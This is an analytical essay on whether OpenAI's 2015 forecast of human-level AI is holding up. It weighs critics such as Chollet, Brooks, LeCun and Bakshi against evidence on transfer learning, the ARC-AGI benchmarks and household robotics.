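The example shows how a developer can produce skill without intelligence. With enough practice data or built-in knowledge, a system can become very good at any number of tasks and still be very bad at the next one. Legg and Hutter's formula does not account for this difference, because a program that was given the answers gets as much reward as one that worked them out.

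Chollet's distinction is a serious problem for the founders' argument about computing power. Brockman's evidence was that networks did better at their tasks as developers gave them more data and computing power. The first card program would have produced the same evidence, because its results would have improved for as long as its owner kept paying for practice games, even though it would not have become any faster at learning a new game.

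But the founding statement was a forecast about performance. If developers could train a system to be skilled enough at virtually every intellectual task, the forecast would come true however inefficiently the system had learned. Chollet's distinction is an objection to the forecast only if some important tasks leave no chance to practise. This is plausible. A program can practise cards by playing against itself, but a small firm does not have a million past problems for a new employee to study.

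Defenders of the gradual path can reasonably answer that GPT-3, after training on an enormous amount of text, could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. A system may therefore be able to learn many tasks efficiently after one inefficient round of training, which would mean that developers can produce some of this efficiency through training too. Chollet's measure would still count all the earlier text as experience. There is good reason to count it when trying to understand intelligence, but it matters much less to an employer who wants the work done.

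The amount of experience a person has had is also hard to measure. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that evolution has built a billion years of experience into the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement. To address this, Chollet proposes that researchers compare AI with people only when both start from similar basic knowledge. The same paper introduced the first ARC-AGI test, which he built on this idea. Leading AI systems made little progress on the test for about five years, then improved very quickly.

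Other researchers have accepted only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* points out that Chollet's definition makes generality a matter of degree, because a more efficient learner can take on a wider range of tasks. On this reading, Chollet thinks that narrow and general AI differ in degree, and that researchers have often measured the wrong thing but could make gradual progress if they measured the right one.

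### One performance and wide competence

People also overestimate AI because they judge it as they would judge a person. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), published the year OpenAI was founded. He also warned that people use "intelligence" to mean so many things that it is hard even to ask when machines will reach human level.

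In an essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI, Brooks (2017) argues that good performance on one task does not imply the wider competence in a machine that it would in a person. When we see a person do one task well, we can usually estimate how well they would do others. Someone who translates a French recipe into English could probably also tell you whether it contains nuts, but a translation network from 2015 could only produce the same English sentences.

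According to Mitchell, this can happen when a network learns a shortcut, a pattern in the training data that leads to correct answers for the wrong reason. For example, it might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. She adds that researchers name their tests after broad abilities such as reading comprehension, although each test covers only a small part of the ability. When a machine outscores people on a reading test, journalists report that it reads better than people do.

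Brooks's warning applies well to the founders' evidence, which came from separate networks. Crediting any of those networks with a person's understanding of pictures or sentences would have been a mistake. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) concluded more bluntly from his essay that anyone who predicts a leap from specialised to general AI without explaining where it will come from is making things up.

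The warning applies less well to a general system. If one trained model can translate the recipe, list the allergens and work out the quantities for six people, anyone can test the second and third abilities instead of inferring them from the first. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, still counted confusing performance with competence among the four of Brooks's seven mistakes that mattered most for AI at that time. The warning is still a good reason to test a model on the task in question, but it can't be used to predict how many tasks the model will pass.

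Brooks wrote that he would not have gone into AI if he had thought AGI was impossible, but that people might not be clever enough to build it, and that it was much further away than most commentators believed. To show how far, he wrote in 2017 that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. This was a useful test because anyone could check it later, and AI has since passed it.

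### Language models as a side road

Since language models became general systems, critics have focused on what the models still lack. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, gave the objection its best-known form, which Goertzel quotes: "On the road to AGI, Large Language Models are an off-ramp." Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence.

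LeCun's objection is narrower than Dreyfus's, because he does not reject neural networks. He could be right about language models, and the founders could still be right that researchers would keep removing constraints, if another kind of network replaced them. But if he is right, much of the recent progress has been toward something other than general intelligence, and the companies that have spent the most on language models are not as far ahead as they look.

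Kriuk (2026), in the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, takes a similar position but concedes more. He grants that language models can handle a wide variety of tasks, such as writing poetry, summarising law and debugging programs, often as well as a competent human generalist. He argues that larger models nevertheless have only "broader narrow intelligence", and compares the result to a pier that keeps getting longer but never becomes a bridge. His reasons are that people still choose the training data, the prompts and the settings, and that the model cannot change its own structure to suit a problem.

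Human-level AI probably does not need this last ability. Kriuk complains that a language model does not turn into a decision tree, a simple chart of yes-or-no questions, when a problem suits one. A person does not turn into one either, but would draw the chart or write a program to produce it, and a language model can do that too. His point about human help is more important, because the Charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous. But the founding statement did not mention autonomy, and a system with the coverage Kriuk describes would already be a long way toward the 2015 target.

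### Requirements that do not reduce to one another

The most systematic recent version of the case is *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), by Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi. It lists 23 properties that he thinks any general intelligence must have. They range from symbol grounding, which means that a system's words connect to real things as well as to other words, to the ability to take part in institutions such as courts. Bakshi draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and includes a property only if at least two independent traditions support it.

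Bakshi argues that no property on the list reduces to any other. He takes this idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1974 that sciences such as economics do not reduce to physics, because the things they study can take indefinitely many physical forms. Money can be coins, paper or entries in a bank's computer, so nobody could restate the laws of economics as laws about metal. Similarly, Bakshi says, a complete account of how words connect to things would not explain how people deal with rivals who hide information. He concludes that progress on one requirement is not by itself progress on the rest, and that no single advance can produce AGI.

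The conclusion does not follow from the argument. Health and school attendance differ in kind, but clean water improves both. Two abilities could likewise differ in kind and still improve together when researchers train a larger network on more varied data. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

Bakshi partly accepts this, since he also offers evidence and predictions. He says that advances in language models have not improved the control of robots' bodies. He also cites a 2025 finding that models can pass tests on the definition of a concept while their internal representation of it is incoherent, the kind of gap Brooks warned about. A weaker example is a score of about 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the second of Chollet's tests, which he uses to show that progress on one test disappears on a harder one. AI systems had already scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2 by the time he published.

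Some of Bakshi's requirements also go beyond anything the founders predicted. He holds that a general intelligence must be able to take part in a legal system as a subject with obligations, which a mere tool cannot do. But a machine that wrote better legal arguments than any lawyer and could not sign a contract would still have matched people at the intellectual part of the job. Bakshi does not say that AGI is impossible. He has examined only six of the 23 requirements in depth, and he acknowledges that he may have mistaken features of human intelligence for features of all intelligence.

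### What would count against the critics

Brooks complained that nobody can refute a claim about a future AI with unlimited powers. The critics' position can become just as hard to refute, because when a machine succeeds at something that supposedly required general intelligence, a critic can always decide that the task did not require it. Goertzel writes that language models can do quite a few things that many experts had expected only from systems with human-level competence overall. This supports the critics' view that impressive abilities can appear without general intelligence, but it also weakens their case, because experts have been poor judges of which abilities need it.

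Bakshi handles this better than most because he names results that would prove him wrong. One would be a single innovation that brings significant gains on at least three of his requirements at two or more of his levels. The comparison would have to include at least three models of the previous generation, and two independent groups would have to review it. He also predicts that no model released in the near future will improve about equally on physical tasks and formal reasoning without special training for either.

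For the other critics, the most telling evidence would be a single system that could learn unfamiliar jobs as people do. It would have to learn jobs unlike anything in its training data, without being retrained for each one, and with about as much instruction as a new employee needs. If it succeeded at most of them, Goertzel could no longer call its scope closed. Chollet would still want to know how much knowledge it had started with. If it was a language model, LeCun would have been wrong that language models are not on the path to human-level AI.

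How researchers built the human-level system would also matter. The critics would be right that the networks of 2015 were not progress toward it if it came from a method that did not build on them, and wrong if it came from a long series of improvements to them. The history would most likely be a mixture, because the founders themselves expected to need new ideas. The two sides would therefore have to agree beforehand on how big a new idea must be to count as a break from the earlier networks.

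## Whether skill learned on one task carries over to others

Transfer occurs when training on one task improves performance on another. Sutskever included it in his 2016 list of unsolved problems. If transfer is common, each narrow success makes the next one easier, and a gradual path to human-level AI is plausible. If it is rare, developers have to train for every task separately.

A proper test of transfer compares how well two copies of a system do a second task when only one of them has trained on the first. Without this comparison, a system that does both tasks well doesn't prove transfer, since its developers may have trained it on both. Most of the famous demonstrations did not include the comparison.

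### Atari and Dota

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described a DeepMind program that used one network design, with the same settings throughout, and beat earlier programs in six of seven games. By 2015 DeepMind had extended the method to 49 games. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. The network takes in the screen and estimates how many points each joystick move will eventually bring. The program then compares these estimates with the points that follow and corrects the network.

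DeepMind scored its agent on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, and set the threshold for human level at 75%. If random play earns 200 points and the tester earns 1,200, for example, the agent needs 950 points to reach human level. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reports that DeepMind's agent reached this threshold in 29 of the 49 games, and that the paper's own version, which runs on cheaper hardware, reached it in 33. That version trained on 200 million frames of each game, or more than 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, whereas DeepMind's tester had practised each game for about two hours.

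A network that had learned one game "could not play another game well", according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). DeepMind had therefore shown a general method rather than a general system. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), a later DeepMind paper, reported the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of a larger set. The agent learned when to explore and when to play for points, which helped in games where its predecessors had failed, but it still had to learn each game from scratch.

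OpenAI ran a much larger experiment with Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Its system, OpenAI Five, lost two matches to professional players in August 2018 and then beat the reigning world champions, OG, in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. It had practised for ten months, playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. OpenAI had limited the game to 17 of its more than 100 heroes.

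None of this skill was useful outside Dota. The learning algorithm was again general enough to reuse, and OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to turn a block, but the hand's network had to start from scratch.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) also describes something closer to transfer. During those ten months, the game's publisher kept changing Dota and OpenAI kept enlarging the network. The team developed a technique it called surgery to carry the learned skill into each new version and continue training. To check the results, it also trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game. This took only two months, and the new network won about 98% of its games against the old one. Carrying skill over had saved the team from restarting after each change, but it had not produced the best player, even within a single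 game.

### Learning from text

By then OpenAI had also found the first sign of another way to carry skill from one task to others. In April 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next character. They found afterwards that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. This was probably because a customer's opinion of a product helps predict the text that follows. OpenAI called this unit the sentiment neuron. With a simple classifier added, the network judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews correctly 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system.

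This was real transfer, because practice at prediction had improved classification. But film reviews resemble product reviews, and the network did less well on other kinds of text. Although the experiment did not produce a general system, it suggested how to build one, since a network trained to predict every kind of text might pick up many skills in the same way.

OpenAI tested this on a large scale with GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. It trained GPT-2 to predict the next word on 8 million web pages, then tested it on tasks it had not been trained for. GPT-2 answered questions about a passage at least as well as three of four earlier systems, which had been trained on more than 127,000 examples. Its summaries were barely better than sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations from French scored 11.5 on a standard scale, far below the 33.5 of the best system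 trained without paired translations.

To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR", which people on the Internet write before summarising something long. This shows that the skill came from learning to predict web pages. The web is full of summaries, translations and answers, so a network trained this way gets some practice at all of them.

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up some tasks from a few examples in the prompt. In OpenAI's test, it correctly answered every two-digit addition and about 80% of three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, so GPT-3 had not just memorised the answers. But it correctly answered only about a quarter of four-digit additions and a tenth of five-digit ones. A child who can add three-digit numbers can add five-digit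 numbers with the same procedure, so what GPT-3 had learned was less general than addition.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were general systems, but they were weaker evidence of transfer. OpenAI did not, for example, train a second GPT-3 on web text with no translations to see how well it could translate.

### One network for 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks. The researchers converted words, images, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints into one long sequence of symbols. Gato learned to predict the next symbol, much as a language model predicts the next word. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

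Gato was a general system, broader than GPT-3. But if learning one task did not help it with others, it was little more than a convenient way to store 604 narrow systems. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on robots and simulated bodies, judged that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework", but added that Gato's developers expected larger versions to generalise much better.

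Researchers had the same difficulty three years later with agents that operate computer programs. In *SEAgent* (2025), training one agent on all the programs at once gave worse results than training a specialist for each. The researchers then trained a single model to imitate the specialists' successful runs and let it practise on all the programs. It did better than the specialists had done on their own programs. We would expect this result if skills carried over between programs, although the extra practice may explain some of the gain. The method also relied on separate narrow training, which fits the founders' view better than the critics'.

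### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Since late 2024, AI companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to improve language models, mainly with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. As with Atari games, the question is whether skill learned this way carries over to other tasks. A language model can already do many tasks before this training, so its new skill in mathematics could be as narrow as skill at one Atari game without anyone noticing.

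*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models that had done well on recent mathematics tests. It compared their gains in mathematics with their results on other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and coding, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Some models had also improved on these other tasks, while others had become worse at them.

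The method of fine-tuning, the further training a model receives after its broad first stage, best predicted whether skills carried over. In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by reinforcement learning also improved at other tasks, while copies that imitated worked solutions often lost general ability. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens good answers the model already produces, and so changes the rest of the network less, while imitation shifts the model toward someone else's way of writing, even on subjects where its own way worked better.

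A second study from 2025, *OMEGA* by Sun, Hu and colleagues, found that skills carried over only to a limited extent even within mathematics. It used reinforcement learning to train models on certain types of problem, then tested them on new problems. The models improved noticeably on harder problems of a type they had practised, much less on problems that combined two skills they had learned separately, and hardly at all on problems where the familiar strategy failed and they had to find a different one. Critics of the gradual path would expect the benefit to shrink in this way as problems became less like those used in training.

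Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds any ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the original models solved as many or more when both had hundreds of attempts. The training had apparently made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find. Other researchers replied that a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that the trained models again do better when such answers are excluded.

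These experiments used fairly small models that anyone can download. The leading companies train larger models on many more kinds of problem, and do not publish comparisons that would show how much training on each kind improves performance on the others. At most, the studies support the conclusion that transfer from mathematics happens, depends on the training method, and weakens as the new task becomes less similar to mathematics.

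### When the training data already covers the test

Even a clear improvement on a second task may not be transfer. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematics and its chemistry score rises. The mathematics may have taught the model something about chemistry. Alternatively, the model may have been trained on thousands of chemistry questions in its first stage of training, and the mathematics may only have made it more likely to work through a problem before answering. The company may also have added chemistry problems to the training without announcing it.

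Which explanation is right matters a lot to a forecast, because only the first kind of improvement would help with a subject that nobody has written about. It doesn't matter to a student who wants help with chemistry homework. Outsiders usually can't tell the two kinds apart because the companies keep most of their training data secret.

New tests help only for a while, because once a test is well known, developers can produce any number of practice problems in the same format, and a model can then do well without having seen any questions from the real test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third of François Chollet's tests, warns that this can happen even to carefully constructed sets of puzzles once "training data expands to directly target the benchmark".

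### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

In the first two of Chollet's tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task is a puzzle with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. For instance, the largest shape in every pair might take on the colour of a dot in the corner.

In December 2025, the highest ARC-AGI-2 score by a commercial model was 37.6%, as verified by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%.

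ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses games instead. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes 135 small, turn-based games that come with no instructions. Over several levels, a player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People with no prior knowledge of the games solved all 135.

ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed and squaring the result, capped at 100%. The human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scores 25% for the level, and if it needed 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

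This standard is strict, so low scores make an AI seem less capable than it is. An AI that solved every level but took three times as many actions as the human would score 11%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

No leading model reached 1% at the launch. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test.

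| Date (2026) | Model | Common harness | Harness that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Several other models soon reached or came close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores, shows Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list does not state which harness was used for each score, but it evidently includes scores from harnesses other than the common one, since it shows GPT-6 at 99.95%.

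The same list contains good evidence for the critics. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 78.1% and 5.81% in October. Both tests require working out an unfamiliar rule, but a model can evidently become very good at doing this in coloured grids without being able to do it in a game. The harness may also have held these models back, and the scoring is harsh, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to either.

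### Practice or adaptation

The rapid rise could have come from practice on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, which Anthropic could have arranged without access to the real ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning.

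Another test gave the suspicion some support. Guanghan Ning found no statistically significant difference between Opus 5 and two other models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games, even though Opus 5 had scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 and Fable 5 about 20%. In a Witness puzzle with common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern fitted training on games of that genre, but his test could not show what Anthropic had trained the model on.

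GPT-6 Astra came later still, so the same doubt applies to it, but practice on similar games is unlikely to fully explain its results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. With the more generous harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that an AI that solved a game would still need much more exploration than a person.

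Astra's result weakens the case of critics who use efficient learning to separate human from artificial intelligence. The Atari agent needed weeks of play to learn a game, while Astra needed fewer moves than most people. But Chollet's full measure also counts everything Astra absorbed in training, so the result does not settle how intelligent Astra is by his definition.

### What the gap between harnesses means

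ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a company built for its own model. Astra's memory features preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long record instead of cutting it off.

In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) about the official harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and once the record grew long enough, the oldest moves disappeared too. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest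 in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed the same effect.

Some harnesses do make a test meaningless, because the people who wrote them have done the learning instead of the model. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness built by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a demonstration that scored 95.3% on the public games because its builders had put as much human intelligence into the harness as they could.

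Chollet set a sensible rule for what to allow on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that any customer could use. OpenAI's memory features meet this rule because they contain no information about any game. They let the model keep what it has worked out for itself.

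The 99.9% is therefore a fair result for Astra with its memory, but it overstates how much the models had improved. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many reports, including one of its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the common harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still about an eightfold increase in two months.

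Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness even at its lowest reasoning effort, compared with 62.7% with the Standard harness at the highest. It would be misleading to say that the harness supplied the intelligence. A person who forgot their whole train of thought after every move, and had only a notepad, would also play badly, and restoring their memory would not tell them the rules.

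ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. That is reasonable for comparing models or for testing how well a model decides what to write down. But the 99.9% figure is more relevant to the founders' forecast, because the forecast was about what AI systems would be able to do, and a system includes its memory.

### How far the evidence reaches

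The critics were right about the evidence the founders had in 2015. Systems that mastered one task did not get better at others, and this was still true of the much larger Dota project. Anyone who took the Atari results as a sign that such networks would reach general intelligence by mastering more games was making the mistake Dreyfus had described.

Breadth came from a different kind of task, predicting text. This is a single task, but text contains traces of almost everything people do with words, so a network that gets better at it gets better at much else. The founders did not foresee this in their statement, though the sentiment neuron shows that OpenAI noticed it early. This breadth supports their expectation that researchers would find ways around the limits, but it is little evidence that narrow skills combine into broad ability on their own.

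Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games give the founders' view further support, because Astra could not have copied each game's rules from its training data. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quoted at the launch, described a step change in solving new environments and in how efficiently the model learns to solve them. But these games are short, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize says that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it did not claim that Astra was AGI. A new employee has to cope with vague goals, colleagues who change their minds, and mistakes that come to light only months later. It is unclear whether a model that can learn a puzzle game in fewer moves than a person could also learn such a job, and a higher score on ARC-AGI-3 can no longer help answer that question.

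## Which limits of 2015 have been removed, and how

The founding statement predicted that researchers would keep whittling away at the constraints on AI, but it did not list them. The people who wrote it soon listed constraints elsewhere, in emails, a research plan and testimony to Congress, so readers can check the prediction item by item.

In February 2016 Musk wrote to Sutskever, in a thread OpenAI has published, that he was surprised how long researchers were taking to "figure out concepts", which did not sound very hard to him. He thought linking many neural networks together might be a large part of the answer. Sutskever replied that solving concepts would still leave transfer, lifetime learning, language and learning without labelled examples unsolved. He also thought talented people mattered more than massive computer clusters.

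Four months later OpenAI (2016) published its technical goals, signed by Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk:

- a metric of progress, to measure how well an agent achieved its user's goals in games, robotics and language tasks
- an off-the-shelf robot that could do basic housework
- an agent that could carry out a complex task described in words, and ask for clarification if the description was ambiguous
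- a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games.

They expected progress on any of these to help with the others, but warned that their current ideas would not be enough. Language worried them in particular. They knew of promising methods for translating and answering questions, but none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions.

In his 2018 testimony, Brockman added harder tasks as the next step toward AGI. He said future systems would devise and run experiments in chemistry or neuroscience, help design drugs and software, operate on patients better than surgeons do, and direct thousands of self-driving cars and drones across a city.

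| Item | Year listed | What researchers tried | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without labels | 2016 | Predicting text | Solved for text, much less so for robots |
| Language | 2016 | Predicting text, then human feedback | Largely solved |
| Transfer | 2016 | Broad training before specific training | Partly solved |
| Lifetime learning | 2016 | Saved notes, and retraining by the developer | Worked around |
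| One agent for many games | 2016 | Reinforcement learning on each game, later language models | Solved for small, unfamiliar games |
| Household robot | 2016 | Simulation at first, now recorded human behaviour | Works in some trials, not dependable |
| Fleets of vehicles | 2018 | Mostly purpose-built systems | In commercial use, usually within set areas |

### Language and games

Pre-training, the broad first stage of a language model's training, solved both language and learning without labels. In this stage the model learns to predict text, and nobody has to label anything because the text itself contains the right answer. Pre-training also removed a third limit of 2015, the need for a separate model for each language task.

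Text prediction alone was not quite enough to meet the 2016 language goal. A network that only predicts text may follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the Internet. OpenAI addressed this by having people judge the model's answers, then using reinforcement learning to make the kind they preferred more likely. In *What could make AI conscious?*, a 2021 Weights & Biases podcast interview, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this work began as safety research. The researchers wanted to put human values into a model and started with the simple problem of telling it which summaries were good. They found that this also made the model more capable.

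OpenAI had expected more from games. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that self-play, in which copies of a program compete with each other, was a key path to AGI. Because the copies improve together, the program always has a challenge at the right level. In July he predicted that researchers would find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting in a competitive simulation with many agents. But he said the project on learning new games quickly was "not where we want to be".

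Self-play produced a Dota champion that could do nothing else, and the agent that could learn many games came from language models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not built to play games, solved nearly all the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its reasoning between moves. These games are much simpler than Dota, so Astra only partly met the 2016 goal. ARC-AGI-3 is also the closest test in use to the metric OpenAI planned, because a single agent has to handle many small environments. However, it includes no robots, and another organisation built it.

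### The robot hand

OpenAI started work in May 2017 on a human-like robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. In June, Sutskever expected that within six months the hand would either solve the cube or spin a pen or a pair of balls. It did not solve the cube until October 2019.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports that a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, chose which faces to turn. A neural network did the harder job of turning them with the hand's fingers without dropping the cube. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation.

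Simulated practice is easy to provide in large amounts, but no simulation reproduces friction and elasticity exactly, so a skill learned there can fail on a real hand. OpenAI addressed this by varying the simulation. The network began with one version of the cube and hand. Each time it became good enough, the software widened the range of cube sizes, weights and friction that the network had to handle. After practising on so many versions, the network could handle the real cube and hand as another variation. It could keep working even while someone prodded the hand with a stuffed giraffe.

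The hand solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26. This was impressive engineering, but it did little to advance household robots, because learning to turn a cube did not teach the hand to pick up a cup.

OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, and Zaremba, who had led it, explained why in an interview with Weights & Biases. The team had thought it could go very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself. He now believed that pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had no equivalent of the text on the Internet. He still believed in the team's approach and said that a robotics company would probably have continued. His account is strong evidence that the planned route had stalled, because he had good reason to defend it.

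Two years before the closure, Brockman had named unlabelled text and simulated data, such as a simulated robot's movements, as ways to rely less on conventional datasets. Training on text led to OpenAI's ChatGPT, but simulation had not produced a general robot by the time the team closed.

OpenAI has been rebuilding its robotics team since January 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, the team grew out of a world-simulation research programme that also took in the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator. This fits Zaremba's other remark in 2021 that robotics might need video models as powerful as the text models of the time.

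OpenAI is also paying for the robotics data it lacked. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that about 100 people were collecting data at OpenAI's San Francisco laboratory, where workers were training a robot arm to do household tasks. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Operations Program Manager* confirms that it runs such facilities.

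In October 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would build a humanoid robot. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, he expected "a cool demo in 2027" and no robots walking the streets until a few years later. Anyone who expected a household robot soon after 2016 will therefore have waited at least eleven years, although OpenAI's technical goals had set no date.

### Household robots today

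Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on six household tasks in *Where Autonomy Works*, a February report from Epoch AI, and found none ready for homes. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom came closest. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence folded T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75% of the time. Cooking was the furthest away. Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but nobody had shown one making a salad or a pasta dish from start to finish. In April, Ticong (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that Stanford's AI Index put humanoid robots' failure rate on household tasks at about 88%.

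Progress has nevertheless been faster than some roboticists expected. In September 2025 Benjie Holson set 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as using a key and hanging up a buttoned shirt, which he expected to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But Rivière and Denain note that the company's success rate on these tasks averaged about 52%, with up to nine hours of training data for most tasks. They also found no evidence that a robot trained to open one lock could open another.

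The best evidence that this limit is shrinking comes from Figure, which makes humanoid robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes the trials that Figure published in September 2026. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. They completed 56% of the trials when Figure had pre-trained their model on a large dataset of human behaviour, and 9% when it had not. The rest of the training was the same in both cases, so this was a proper test of transfer.

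Figure tested its own product, so an independent repeat would be useful. The robots had also practised the same chores elsewhere, so the result shows transfer to new homes but not to new chores. Even so, a sixfold improvement from pre-training suggests that the method behind language models also works for robots, if someone can collect enough data. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest tasks now starts from a pre-trained model.

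The NEO robot, which people can already order from 1X for $20,000, shows how much is left to do. It can do only basic chores by itself, and for anything unfamiliar the owner can book a 1X employee to steer it through a virtual-reality headset. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article, describes an early demonstration in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and almost fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was controlling it throughout, so better AI alone would not have fixed these problems, and the robot's body and controls also have to improve.

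### Vehicles, experiments and surgery

Robots have become much better at moving around than at handling objects. Rivière and Denain report that self-driving cars are spreading widely, that wheeled robots and drones deliver food in parts of several cities, and that thousands of driverless trucks operate in remote mines. They explain that navigation tolerates larger errors, because a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

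This still falls short of what Brockman described to Congress, AI directing thousands of cars and drones together. Purpose-built systems already worked well for delivery and underwater inspection, so companies could solve these problems one at a time without a general system.

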